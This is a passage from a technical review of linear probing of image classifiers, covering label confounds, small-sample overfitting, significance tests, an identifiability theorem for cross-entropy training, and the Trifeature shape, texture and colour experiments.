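Top-factor labels create a different confound, in which one decodable attribute can raise probe accuracy on the others slightly above chance. Each image has at most one top factor, so an image whose top factor is pose is a negative example for the other fifteen attributes. In a sample balanced for "pattern", about 34% of the negative images have pose as their top factor, and none of the positive images do. A probe that detected these pose images perfectly and classified all the others as "pattern" would score 67%. If it detected only 60% of the pose images and mistook 40% of the others for pose images, it would score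 about 53%.

### Balancing by class

For a rare attribute, balancing by class keeps as many images as ordinary undersampling does. The validation set has 50 images of each class, so nearly every darker image has plenty of images in its class that are not darker. Drawing one of these for each darker image gives 515 matched pairs. For pose, where negative images are scarcer, the matched sample could have up to 20,276 images.

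Both images of a pair should go into the same split. If the darker image of a jellyfish pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, a probe that associates jellyfish with "darker" gets the test image wrong, and its accuracy can fall below 50%. When pairs are kept together, every class has equally many positive and negative test images, so a probe that uses only class scores exactly 50%.

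Matching on all the other attributes too is not feasible, because fifteen yes-or-no attributes have 32,768 combinations, far more than the number of darker images. A practical alternative is to measure how well the known confounds predict the label. The researcher fits a probe using only the image's class and its other fifteen labels, then checks whether adding the network's features raises held-out accuracy. Facebook Research's *Understanding model mistakes with human annotations of ImageNet*, the page that distributes the labels, provides a software package for loading them, so anyone can run this check. The check covers only labelled confounds, so the probe could still rely on an unlabelled one, such as a watermark or the type of camera.

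### Fitting 2,048 weights to 133 images

For "brighter", undersampling leaves 133 training images, and the probe on ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights and an offset. To separate the training images, it is enough to find weights for which

$$w \cdot h_i + b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if image } i \text{ is brighter} \\ -1 & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

These are 133 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns. They have a solution for any assignment of labels if the 133 feature vectors, each with a 1 appended for the offset, are linearly independent. Feature vectors of photographs almost always are, even those of the 721 training images for "darker".

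Infinitely many sets of weights solve the equations, and the L2 penalty favours small ones. But most of the 2,048 features will show some accidental difference between the two groups of training images, and each accidental difference adds noise to the probe's answers on new images. An idealised calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that every feature has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages of the two groups lie two standard deviations apart. With unlimited data a probe would be 84% accurate. A simple probe that takes the difference between the two group averages, estimated from $n$ training images with $d$ features, has an accuracy of about

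$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,048 features, this is 82% for the 14,193 training images of "pose" and only 60% for the 133 of "brighter". With the 768 features of ViT-B/16, it is 65% for "brighter".

Real features are correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and the loss in accuracy. Still, a low score on a rare attribute may be due more to the small number of images than to the network, so ranking the sixteen attributes by accuracy without first equalising the sample sizes would be a mistake.

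The test set is a problem too. For a probe that guesses on 57 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{57}} \approx 0.066.$$

Each image changes accuracy by 1.75 percentage points, and random guessing would get at least 34 images right (60% accuracy) about 9% of the time.

### Emeralds and random vectors

In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) checked directly for accidental separation with even fewer images. They had 37 photographs of emeralds, which a certified gemologist had graded by their inclusions, or internal flaws, as eye-clean (21), moderately included (9) or heavily included (7). They fitted probes to the 768 features of each of four ViT-B/16 networks trained by different methods. They fitted each probe to 36 images and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every image had been the test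 image once.

The control replaced the features with 768 random numbers per image, drawn from a normal distribution. These numbers contain no information about the emeralds, yet a flat boundary can separate any 36 of the emeralds perfectly. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the three grades. For one grade, the AUC is the probability that a random stone of that grade gets a higher score for that grade than a random stone of another grade. Chance is 0.5.

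| Features | Accuracy, logistic regression | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.5% | 0.768 | 0.604 |
| SigLIP2 | 48.6% | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| MAE | 48.6% | 0.636 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | 43.2% | 0.625 | 0.470 |
| Random numbers | 56.8% | 0.474 | 0.689 |

Logistic regression on the random numbers gave an AUC slightly below chance, so the linear probe's fit to the training images did not carry over to held-out ones. XGBoost, a much more flexible classifier built from decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.689 on the same random numbers. MAE's AUC of 0.713 with XGBoost is therefore weak evidence, even though it passed a test in which Hackett and colleagues shuffled the grades 1,000 times (p = 0.023). They advise treating the non-linear results only as a source of hypotheses.

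The accuracies again show the problem with uneven labels. Always answering "eye-clean" is right for 21 of the 37 stones (56.8%), the same score as the random numbers. The supervised network's probe got only 22 right, although its AUC was clearly above chance (p = 0.003).

Random vectors, like shuffled labels, check the probe and the sample size. They cannot replace an untrained network, because its features depend on the image. They also do not detect confounds, because a confound is real information about the image.

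To test for confounds, the team also edited each of the 21 eye-clean photographs, adding dark deposits inside the stone while leaving its outline, lighting and background unchanged. After the edits, the probe on the supervised network stopped predicting "eye-clean" for 4 stones, the one on SigLIP2 for 8, the one on DINOv3 for 1 and the one on MAE for none. Editing the attribute while holding the rest of the picture fixed is the strictest form of joint balancing, though traces of the editing might also affect a probe's predictions. For "darker" and "brighter", a researcher could automate the edits by rescaling the pixels.

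### Ten resamplings and 85 tests

Reizinger and colleagues used a t-test over the ten resamplings to test whether each of their 85 accuracies was above 50%. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about four of these tests would be significant even if every probe performed at chance. They therefore divided the threshold by 85, which gives 0.00059. The main text prints the divisor as "17.5", meaning 17 × 5.

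The correction for the number of tests is sound, but the t-test treats the ten accuracies as independent. For ten accuracies with mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $s$, it computes

$$t = \frac{\bar{a} - 0.5}{s\sqrt{1/10}}.$$

The ten resamplings reuse the same images. With undersampling, all ten samples for "brighter" contain the same 95 positive images. Each training set takes 70% of them, so any two training sets share about 70% of their positives, and any two test sets share about 30%. If those 95 images are unusually easy to classify, all ten scores will be too high. Running 1,000 resamplings instead of ten would shrink the standard error tenfold, but it would not add any new positive images.

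Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed an approximate correction that replaces $1/10$ with

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}} = \frac{1}{10} + \frac{30}{70} \approx 0.53.$$

The second term does not shrink with more resamplings. For this design, the correction makes the standard error 2.3 times as large. If the ten accuracies average 57% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the ordinary test gives $t = 5.5$, which is significant at the 0.00059 threshold (a two-sided test requires $t$ of about 5.2). The corrected test gives $t = 2.4$ and a p-value of about 0.04, which is not significant at that threshold.

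Common attributes are less vulnerable to chance results. With more than 6,000 test images for pose, even 53% accuracy is hard to explain by chance. But a probe with 53% accuracy barely detects pose, and readers can miss this when a chart marks the result with a star for significance.

### Testing trained against untrained networks

Testing whether training made an attribute easier to read also requires comparing the trained network's probe with the untrained network's, rather than comparing each with 50%. Suppose the trained network's probe scores 58% and the untrained one's 54%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The trained network's score is four standard errors above chance and passes the strict threshold, while the untrained network's is only two above and fails. But if the errors are independent, the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a difference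 of at least 4 points in either direction would occur about 16% of the time if there were no true difference.

A better test compares the two probes on the same images, using one sample balanced jointly for attribute and class and the same split for both networks. The features need rescaling to the same spread, because the L2 penalty restricts a probe more when its features are small. Each probe should get the penalty strength that works best for it on part of the training data. Cross-validation, which splits the images into, say, ten parts and tests on each in turn, gives a held-out prediction for every image.

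Images that both probes get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference in accuracy. What counts is $n_{10}$, the number that only the trained network's probe gets right, and $n_{01}$, the number that only the untrained network's probe gets right. The difference is

$$\frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{n},$$

and if the two probes are equally accurate, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. This is McNemar's test. If the probes disagree on 100 of 309 images of "darker" and the trained network wins 60 to 40, it leads by 6.5 points, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

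Repeating the comparison with several untrained networks would show how much the result depends on one set of random weights. For repeated splits, the correction by Nadeau and Bengio applies to the differences as well as to the accuracies. Testing each label with each architecture would make 34 comparisons, with a significance threshold of 0.05/34. At that threshold, if the two probes disagree on a third of the images, detecting a true lead of five percentage points with 80% probability takes roughly 2,100 test images. Even with cross-validation, only nine of the sixteen attributes have that many images in a balanced sample.

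## Why training on class labels might make other factors linear

The theorem in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* gives a reason why training on class labels could make brightness or pose linearly decodable, although the labels include neither. It applies to networks that predict the labels as well as possible, on images generated in a particular way. Reizinger and colleagues first proved this for training in which every image is its own class, then extended the proof to ordinary labels.

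The result belongs to identifiability theory, which studies when one can recover the quantities that produced a set of data from the data alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on self-supervised learning, explains the idea with an imaginary renderer. The renderer takes the object "car", the colour red and a position as inputs, and outputs a photo of a red car. The inputs are the latent variables, and the renderer is the data-generating process.

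### The assumed origin of the images

In the theorem, each image has $d$ latent variables. Together they form a vector $z$ of length 1, which is a point on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each class $c$ has its own vector $v_c$ on the same sphere, and the latent vectors of its images scatter around $v_c$ with the von Mises–Fisher density

$$p(z \mid c) = C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}.$$

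This is roughly a bell curve on the sphere. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly the latents cluster around the class vector, and $C_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. A fixed map $g$ turns the latent vector into an image, $x = g(z)$. The map is injective, so different latent vectors never produce the same image. All classes are equally common.

The network's encoder $f$ computes $d$ features from the image, and training minimises the expected cross-entropy of a linear head with weight vectors $w_c$,

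$$L(f, W) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{w_c \cdot f(x)}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot f(x)}}\right],$$

where $c$ is the correct class of $x$. The theorem's conclusion is that if $f$ and $W$ reach the lowest possible value of $L$, and the class vectors are diverse enough, then $f(g(z)) = Az$ for some matrix $A$. A linear probe could then recover every latent variable without error.

### From class probabilities to latents

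The proof starts from the standard fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true class probabilities given the image. The network can reach that minimum here, for instance by inverting $g$ and setting $w_c = \kappa v_c$.

Because $g$ is injective, knowing the image amounts to knowing $z$. Bayes' rule with equally common classes then gives

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{\kappa\, v_k \cdot z}}.$$

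The constant $C_d(\kappa)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels. What remains has the same form as the network's softmax. Let $h(z) = f(g(z))$ be the features of the image with latent vector $z$. Setting the two sets of probabilities equal, dividing by the probability of a reference class 0 and taking logarithms gives

$$(w_c - w_0) \cdot h(z) = \kappa\, (v_c - v_0) \cdot z.$$

There is one such equation for each class other than the reference. Stacked into matrices, they read $\tilde{W} h(z) = \kappa \tilde{V} z$. If the differences $v_c - v_0$ span all $d$ directions, the right-hand side varies in $d$ independent directions as $z$ moves over the sphere. The left-hand side must do so too, which means that $\tilde{W}$ has rank $d$ and one can solve for the features:

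$$h(z) = \kappa\, (\tilde{W}^\top \tilde{W})^{-1} \tilde{W}^\top \tilde{V}\, z = A z.$$

A small case has two latent dimensions, $\kappa = 2$, and three class vectors on a circle at 0°, 120° and 240°. For an image whose latent vector is at 60°, the products $v_c \cdot z$ are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the true class probabilities are 48.8%, 48.8% and 2.4%. An optimal network outputs exactly these numbers, and they are enough to find the latent vector:

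$$z_1 = \frac{1}{6}\left[\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} + \log\frac{p_1}{p_3}\right], \qquad z_2 = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{3}} \log\frac{p_2}{p_3}.$$

The three log ratios are 0, 3 and 3, which gives $z = (0.5, 0.87)$, the point at 60°. Each log ratio is the difference between two class scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the features, so both coordinates of $z$ are also weighted sums of the features.

With only two classes, at 0° and 180°, this fails. The single log ratio is $4z_1$, which does not depend on $z_2$. Latent vectors at 60° and −60° give the same class probabilities (88% and 12%), and an optimal network may give them the same features. The differences between class vectors can span $d$ dimensions only if there are at least $d + 1$ class vectors.

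### Where the linearity comes from

Roeder and colleagues showed part of this result in 2021, as *Exponential Family Attention* (2025) recounts. If two networks of this form give the same probabilities and the labels are diverse enough, their features differ only by a linear map. This requires no assumption about latent variables. Reizinger and colleagues add the link to the latents. This link depends on the von Mises–Fisher density, whose logarithm is linear in $z$. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), which extends their theorem, makes this dependence on linearity explicit by assuming that the true class probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of the latents.

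So the theorem's result applies to one particular way of measuring each factor. Suppose the latents are spread evenly over an ordinary sphere in three-dimensional space, which makes each coordinate uniform between −1 and 1. If a researcher recorded the cube of a coordinate instead, a linear probe on perfect features would get an $R^2$ of only 0.84, although the cube contains the same information. Nothing guarantees that people judge brightness or size on the scale on which the class log-odds are linear.

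The theorem also covers only factors that are related to the class. If every class vector has the same value in some direction, the differences between class vectors are zero there, and the network can ignore that direction without increasing its loss. Brightness is probably related to the class, since jellyfish photographs tend to be darker than those of ski slopes. Whether a dog faces left or right probably is not, because people photograph collies and terriers from either side about equally often. Training usually mirrors half the pictures at random, which makes the balance exact. If a probe could decode which way a dog faces from a classifier's features, the theorem would not explain it.

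*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), which shares authors with the original paper, takes the result to suggest that networks may learn rich representations of the world's latent variables rather than just memorising shortcuts. However, the theorem does not distinguish such representations from shortcuts. If ducks usually appear on water, the presence of water is a latent variable that differs between classes, so an optimal network should encode it linearly too.

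### Simulations with known latents

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, where they could vary the assumptions. They trained each network on class labels, then measured the forward $R^2$ for the true latents.

| Simulated data | Forward $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 5 latent dimensions | 99.8% |
| 10 latent dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 latent dimensions | 82.1% |
| Tightly concentrated classes | 65.5% |
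| Normal noise around the class vectors | 99.6% |
| Laplace noise around the class vectors | 85.4% |

The theorem holds in any number of dimensions if there are enough classes, so the fall at 20 dimensions probably comes from training on finite data with an optimiser that stops before reaching the minimum. Networks with 768 or 2,048 features could have the same problem, although they also train on far more images.

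Normal noise breaks the letter of the assumptions but hardly their substance. The logarithm of a normal density contains $-\lVert z - v_c \rVert^2$, and when two classes have the same spread, the term $\lVert z \rVert^2$ cancels from their log ratio and leaves a linear function of $z$. Laplace noise has no such property. In one dimension, for two classes centred on −1 and 1 with a scale of 1, the log ratio is

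$$|z + 1| - |z - 1|,$$

which equals $2z$ between the centres and stays at 2 for every $z$ above 1. Latents of 1.5 and 3 therefore give the same class probabilities. Having more classes, with centres in other places, fills in some of the gaps, but the relation still bends at each centre.

The low score for tightly concentrated classes matters most for photographs. In the circle example with $\kappa = 50$ instead of 2, latents typically deviate from their class vector by about 8°, while the boundary to the next class is 60° away. For an image at the centre of its class, the true probability of either other class is about $3 \times 10^{-33}$. A network that outputs $10^{-20}$ has practically the same loss, so training has almost no gradient to correct the error.

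Tight classes also have little internal variation. With five dimensions and $\kappa = 50$, only about 8% of the variance in the latents lies within classes if the class vectors are evenly spread. An $R^2$ of 65.5% therefore suggests that the network lost more than the details within each class. It probably also arranged the classes in a way that no linear map could turn into the true arrangement. Photographs seem closer to this case than to the one with an $R^2$ of 99.8%, because few pictures of a golden retriever could be mistaken for pictures of a fire engine.

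### Rendered images

The next test used images from a standard collection of benchmarks for recovering known factors. *dSprites* contains simple white shapes on a black background, *Shapes 3D* contains rendered objects in a coloured room, and *MPI3D real* contains photographs of a robot arm holding an object. Reizinger and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on simple classification tasks and compared linear readouts from its features with those from the pixels. The table gives three of the correlations between predicted and true values.

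| Factor | Pixels | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, azimuth (viewing angle) | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI3D real, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Linear decoding from pixels works well on dSprites because position is nearly a weighted sum of pixels. Adding up the column numbers of the white pixels and dividing by the shape's area gives the shape's average column. A fixed weighted sum is not quite exact, because the area varies with the shape's size, but it is close enough to leave ResNet-18 little room for improvement.

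By contrast, no fixed set of pixel weights can follow azimuth. Turning the view moves the edges between walls, floor and object, but the colours of these surfaces vary from image to image, so the same turn can make a given pixel lighter in one image and darker in another. The features of ResNet-18 account for about 86% of the variance in azimuth (the square of 0.93). They account for only 50% of the variance in the robot arm's vertical position, up from 19% for the pixels but well short of the perfect linear relation in the theorem.

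The comparison has no untrained network, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture, and wide untrained networks can also make factors linearly readable. Kutluozen and colleagues later provided untrained baselines on related data, though for a vision transformer with a different kind of training. Their pretrained network had an average forward $R^2$ of 0.42 on dSprites, against 0.16 for an untrained one, and 0.85 against 0.61 on a realistic rendering of MPI3D. The pretrained and untrained networks tied on Shapes 3D, where ResNet-18 had its largest lead over the pixels, so some of that lead may come from the architecture. But the averages include the colours of the room, which are much easier to read than azimuth, and the proper comparison would be with an untrained ResNet-18.

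### A thousand classes, 768 or 2,048 features

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the differences between class vectors span at most 999 dimensions. ViT-B/16's 768 features are within this limit, but ResNet-50's 2,048 exceed it. The older result on pairs of networks has the same limit. *Exponential Family Attention* states it as at most $K - 1$ features for $K$ classes, and the proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) also uses one more label than there are features. For a classifier with ten classes, the limit would be nine features.

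Even with enough classes, the theorem may not apply to ViT-B/16. It requires the true class vectors to differ in all 768 directions, which no one can check for photographs. It also assumes exactly as many latents as features, and photographs almost certainly have more than 768 independent factors, since so much can vary in the background alone.

*Complete or Sparse* drops the requirement that the two numbers match. It splits the features into a part that affects the class probabilities and a remainder that does not. At the optimum, the first part is linear in the latents that matter for classification. The second can be any function of them, or nothing at all. In ResNet-50, at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions belong to the second part. (Changing all class scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, which adds one direction to the 1,048 that affect no score.)

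*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows why with a simple construction. Any classifier with features $h(x)$ can be given an extra feature $q(x)$, such as the brightness of the image, with a weight of zero in the head, and the loss stays the same. The original theorem rules this out only because it assumes the network has no spare features.

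A probe on ResNet-50 may therefore succeed by using directions that the theorem does not constrain. One could test this by projecting the features onto the span of the differences between the head's weight vectors and refitting the probe. If "texture" could be decoded only from the full features, the theorem could not explain the probe's success.

The assumption of equal class sizes, which Reizinger and colleagues list among their limitations, matters less. If some classes are more common than others, each log ratio gains a constant, which the offsets $b_c$ in an ordinary classification head can absorb.

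### Angles and poses

Angles fit the theorem poorly. If an object can turn all the way round, pictures at 359° and 1° are almost identical, and so are their features in a continuous network. A linear readout can't output 359 for one and 1 for the other. Suppose the features contain the cosine and sine of the angle exactly. For evenly spread angles, the best linear prediction of the angle itself then has

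$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

Probing the same network for the cosine and sine instead would give an $R^2$ of 1. The problem doesn't arise for the azimuth in Shapes 3D because it covers only 60°.

Symmetric objects cause a different failure. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so two different latent angles produce the same image. The map $g$ is therefore not injective, and no network could tell the two angles apart.

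Reizinger and colleagues name pose as a limitation for a related reason. The rotations of an object in three dimensions form a space called SO(3), which is not a sphere. Points on a sphere in four dimensions can represent these rotations, but opposite points represent the same rotation and so produce the same picture. A feature that is linear in the point would have to take opposite values for two identical pictures, which is impossible unless it is always zero. The nine entries of a rotation matrix do not have this ambiguity and would make better targets for a probe, but the theorem does not cover them.

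### Networks that are nearly optimal

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem describes a network at the exact minimum of the loss, which no real network reaches. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives imperfect optimisation and insufficiently rich models as reasons why the exact result may fail. In general, a network close to the minimum need not have features that are close to linear. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* constructs pairs of networks whose probabilities are arbitrarily close, as measured by excess cross-entropy, but whose features no linear map can bring close together.

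The gap comes from unlikely classes. If the true probability that a dog photograph shows a teapot is one in a million and the network outputs one in a billion, the log ratio is off by 6.9. The proof relies on these log ratios, so such an error can distort the features considerably, yet it raises the expected cross-entropy for the photograph by only about 0.000006.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small excess cross-entropy does limit the errors if every class has at least some minimum probability $\tau$ for every image. The bound on the squared error in the class scores is the excess cross-entropy multiplied by

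$$\frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}.$$

With 1,000 classes, $\tau$ can be at most 0.001, so the multiplier is at least 190,000. They themselves conclude that the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

They also showed the effect on synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture was made with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a certain colour. They trained a "teacher" network with ten features on both the classes and the attributes. Then they trained "student" networks of the same design to imitate its outputs, either by matching its probabilities, which is close to ordinary cross-entropy training, or by matching its class scores directly. Linear probes on the features gave these results.

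| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student matching probabilities | 93% | 6% |
| Student matching scores (absolute error) | 92% | 75% |
| Student matching scores (squared error) | 92% | 72% |

Guessing gets the attribute right 3% of the time. The student that matched probabilities classified the birds slightly more accurately than its teacher but had almost no linear information about the attributes. The other students show that the teacher's class scores did contain much of this information, mostly in the scores of classes to which it assigned very low probabilities. The experiment has 33 classes and ten features, which easily meets the condition on the number of classes, so having too few classes can't explain the result.

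This shows that good class predictions alone are not enough to keep such attributes, but because the teacher had learned them from explicit labels, it does not show that ordinary classifiers lose them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the dynamics of early training, may explain the linear features that Reizinger and colleagues observed.

Long training can also move a network away from the theorem's optimum. In the theorem, an image belongs to each class with some probability, but a training set gives each image one label. A network that can memorise the training set can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probability of that label towards 100%, whatever else is in the picture. Papyan and colleagues described this end state in 2020 and called it neural collapse. As *MahaVar* (2026) defines it, the features of all images in a class converge on the class mean, and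 the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest mean. A probe on a fully collapsed network could still recover how bright a class typically is, but not which jellyfish photograph is darker than the others, so on a sample balanced by class it would score 50% on "darker".

ImageNet classifiers appear to retain substantial variation between the features of images in the same class. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements of the ratio of within-class to between-class feature variance. The ratio was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subsample of ImageNet with 600 training images per class. Variation that large could encode brightness or pose, though not necessarily linearly.

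## Shape, texture and colour before and after training

Photographs contain confounds that nobody has fully measured, and it is often unclear whether an attribute helped the network with its task. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) avoided both problems in *What shapes feature representations?* by generating their own images and choosing which attribute determined the label. They then compared how well a linear probe could decode each attribute before and after training.

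### Images with independent attributes

Their main dataset, Trifeature, combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each of the 1,000 combinations. Each image shows one shape at a random position, tilted by up to 45 degrees. Every shape appears equally often in every texture and every colour, so shape does not help a probe predict texture. Such full joint balancing is not feasible for the sixteen attributes of ImageNet-X.

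Each network learned to identify one target attribute from 3,430 images with seven shapes, seven textures and seven colours. In every validation image, at least one of the other two attributes had a value that did not appear in the training images. A network trained on shape, for instance, had to recognise triangles in new colours or textures, so it could not succeed by memorising combinations of attributes.

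The second dataset contains 3,250 Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The networks learned 23 of the 26 letters, so chance is 1/23 (4.3%), compared with 1/7 (14.3%) for Trifeature.

Hermann and Lampinen trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers from 4,096 units each to 29 for Trifeature and 95 for Navon, because these datasets had few classes. They probed AlexNet after its last convolutional layer and after each narrowed layer, and ResNet-50 before and after its final averaging step.

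*What shapes feature representations?* used a logistic regression probe with one output per value of the attribute. It fitted the probe with 36 combinations of learning rate and penalty and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which makes all the scores slightly too high. According to the appendix, the inputs also differed slightly, as images were normalised by the mean and spread of the training data for the trained networks but not for the untrained ones.

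### Decoding before training

The probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. In both architectures, it decoded shape less accurately and texture least accurately, though both were well above chance.

On the Navon letters, the probe decoded shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only about 25% from ResNet-50. ResNet-50's last block outputs about eleven times as many numbers as the AlexNet layer, so AlexNet's higher accuracy does not come from having more features. An untrained baseline is therefore valid only for the architecture and layer it came from.

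Accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, even though these were also untrained. Some of the drop is probably due to the narrowing of these layers, which reduces 9,216 numbers to 29 for Trifeature. An AlexNet of the usual width might lose less accuracy.

ImageNet classes are also somewhat easier to decode from the features of untrained networks than from pixels. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier on 4,096 features from untrained ResNet-18 networks reached 10.3% accuracy across 1,000 classes, compared with 3.4% for a linear classifier on the pixels.

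### What training adds and removes

Training made the target attribute easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other attributes became harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen call these changes enhancement and suppression, and found them in both architectures and on both datasets.

Comparing the trained network's probe accuracy only with chance would miss the suppression. Suppose a probe decodes the small letters of the Navon figures with 60% accuracy before training and 25% after the network has been trained to classify the large ones. Training has removed more than half of the accuracy, but on 500 test images 25% is still more than twenty standard errors above the chance level of 4.3%. A researcher who looked only at the trained network would therefore conclude that it had learned about texture.

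In Trifeature, shape remained decodable above chance even in networks trained to name colour, a task for which shape was useless. Decodable shape is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses shape, or that training encouraged it to. This weakens one interpretation of the ImageNet-X result. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* takes the presence of shape information in the trained networks as a sign that ordinary training may mitigate shortcut learning (reliance on cues, such as texture, that fail on other images).

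Hermann and Lampinen did not test why the other attributes become harder to decode, but the loss function suggests a mechanism. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is

$$\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, w_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $w_k$ is its weight vector in the head, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a red triangle and a blue one have different features, and the difference affects the class scores, it will cause errors on some images. Gradient descent can reduce these errors by turning the weight vectors away from colour, or by removing colour from the directions that the head reads, and it normally does some of both. Colour information in other directions gets no direct push from this gradient, which could be why some of it survives.

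The team also compared whole representations by calculating how dissimilar each network's features were for every pair of images, then correlating these dissimilarities between networks. The average correlation was 0.62 for two networks trained on shape, 0.41 for two trained on texture and 0.62 for two untrained networks. Networks trained on one attribute resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another attribute. This fits the probing results, in which a network trained on shape has less colour information than an untrained network, and a network trained on colour has more.

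### When two attributes predict the label

In many real datasets, more than one attribute predicts the class. To study this, Hermann and Lampinen made versions of Trifeature in which, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could predict the class from either shape or colour. They fitted the probes to images in which the attributes were independent, so a probe for shape could not succeed by using colour.

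| Attributes that both predict the label | Easier to decode after training | Below its untrained level in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Colour | Shape, at the last convolutional and first fully connected layers |
| Shape and texture | Shape | Texture, at the last convolutional layer |

In each pair, the attribute that was easier to decode before training remained easier afterwards, and the same was true in ResNet-50. The other attribute could become less decodable than it was in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. This is probably because once the network can classify images by colour, the errors $p_k - y_k$ are close to zero, which leaves little gradient for learning to detect shape.

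In another set of experiments, one attribute always determined the label and a second matched it only some of the time. With a matching probability of 0.5, for example, half the triangles were red and the others had random other colours. Training mostly left the decodability of the second attribute unchanged or reduced it, and the size of the reduction hardly depended on the matching probability. The second attribute became slightly easier to decode only at 0.9. Training did not make it easier to decode at 0.7, even though a network could have classified about 70% of the images correctly from that attribute alone.

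This is consistent with the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, in which an optimal network encodes every factor that differs between classes. The theorem assumes that each of these factors changes the class probabilities even when the others are known. In Trifeature, colour adds no information about the class once the shape is known, so an optimal network can ignore it. How far the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends partly on how often one attribute is enough to identify the class.

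### An easy cue and a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network can favour an easy cue over a more reliable one. They used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy cue, which a weighted sum of the digits can detect. The other half contained a hard cue, the exclusive or (XOR) of two digits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum can compute this, because each digit on its own is unrelated to the answer. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples to predict a label that the hard cue matched 90% of the time.

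When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard cue. An ideal classifier would do the opposite. If the two cues disagree, the odds that the hard one is right are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{9}{4},$$

so the best policy is always to follow the hard cue. Lack of data was not the problem, since networks of the same design learned the hard cue from the same number of examples when the easy cue was less reliable.

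A probe could decode the hard cue well only from networks that used it. In networks that used the easy cue instead, a probe with a hidden layer, fitted to 2,048 examples, did little better than a linear one, so these networks had not simply stored the hard cue in a nonlinear form. Probes could still decode individual inputs to a cue with about 80% accuracy, even when that cue was useless. The networks had therefore kept some information about the hard cue's inputs but had not combined them.

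Suppression has a weaker meaning here than in the image experiments. Before training, probes decoded the easy cue with about 75% accuracy and the hard cue no better than chance. Training therefore could not have made the hard cue less decodable, and suppression here means only that the easy cue prevented the network from learning the hard one.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found a similar effect in images. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square. The square's colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the circle's colour did so less often. When the circle was larger, the network relied on the circle's colour more than an ideal classifier would. They measured this reliance from the network's answers and did not probe its features, so the experiment does not show whether the square's colour had also become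 harder to decode.

### Networks with random weights or random labels

An untrained baseline cannot show whether decodability after training depends on meaningful labels. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) compared networks trained on correct labels with two kinds of deliberately flawed network. One kind was untrained, with random weights. The other had learned training sets with some or all labels randomised, which it could do only by memorising images.

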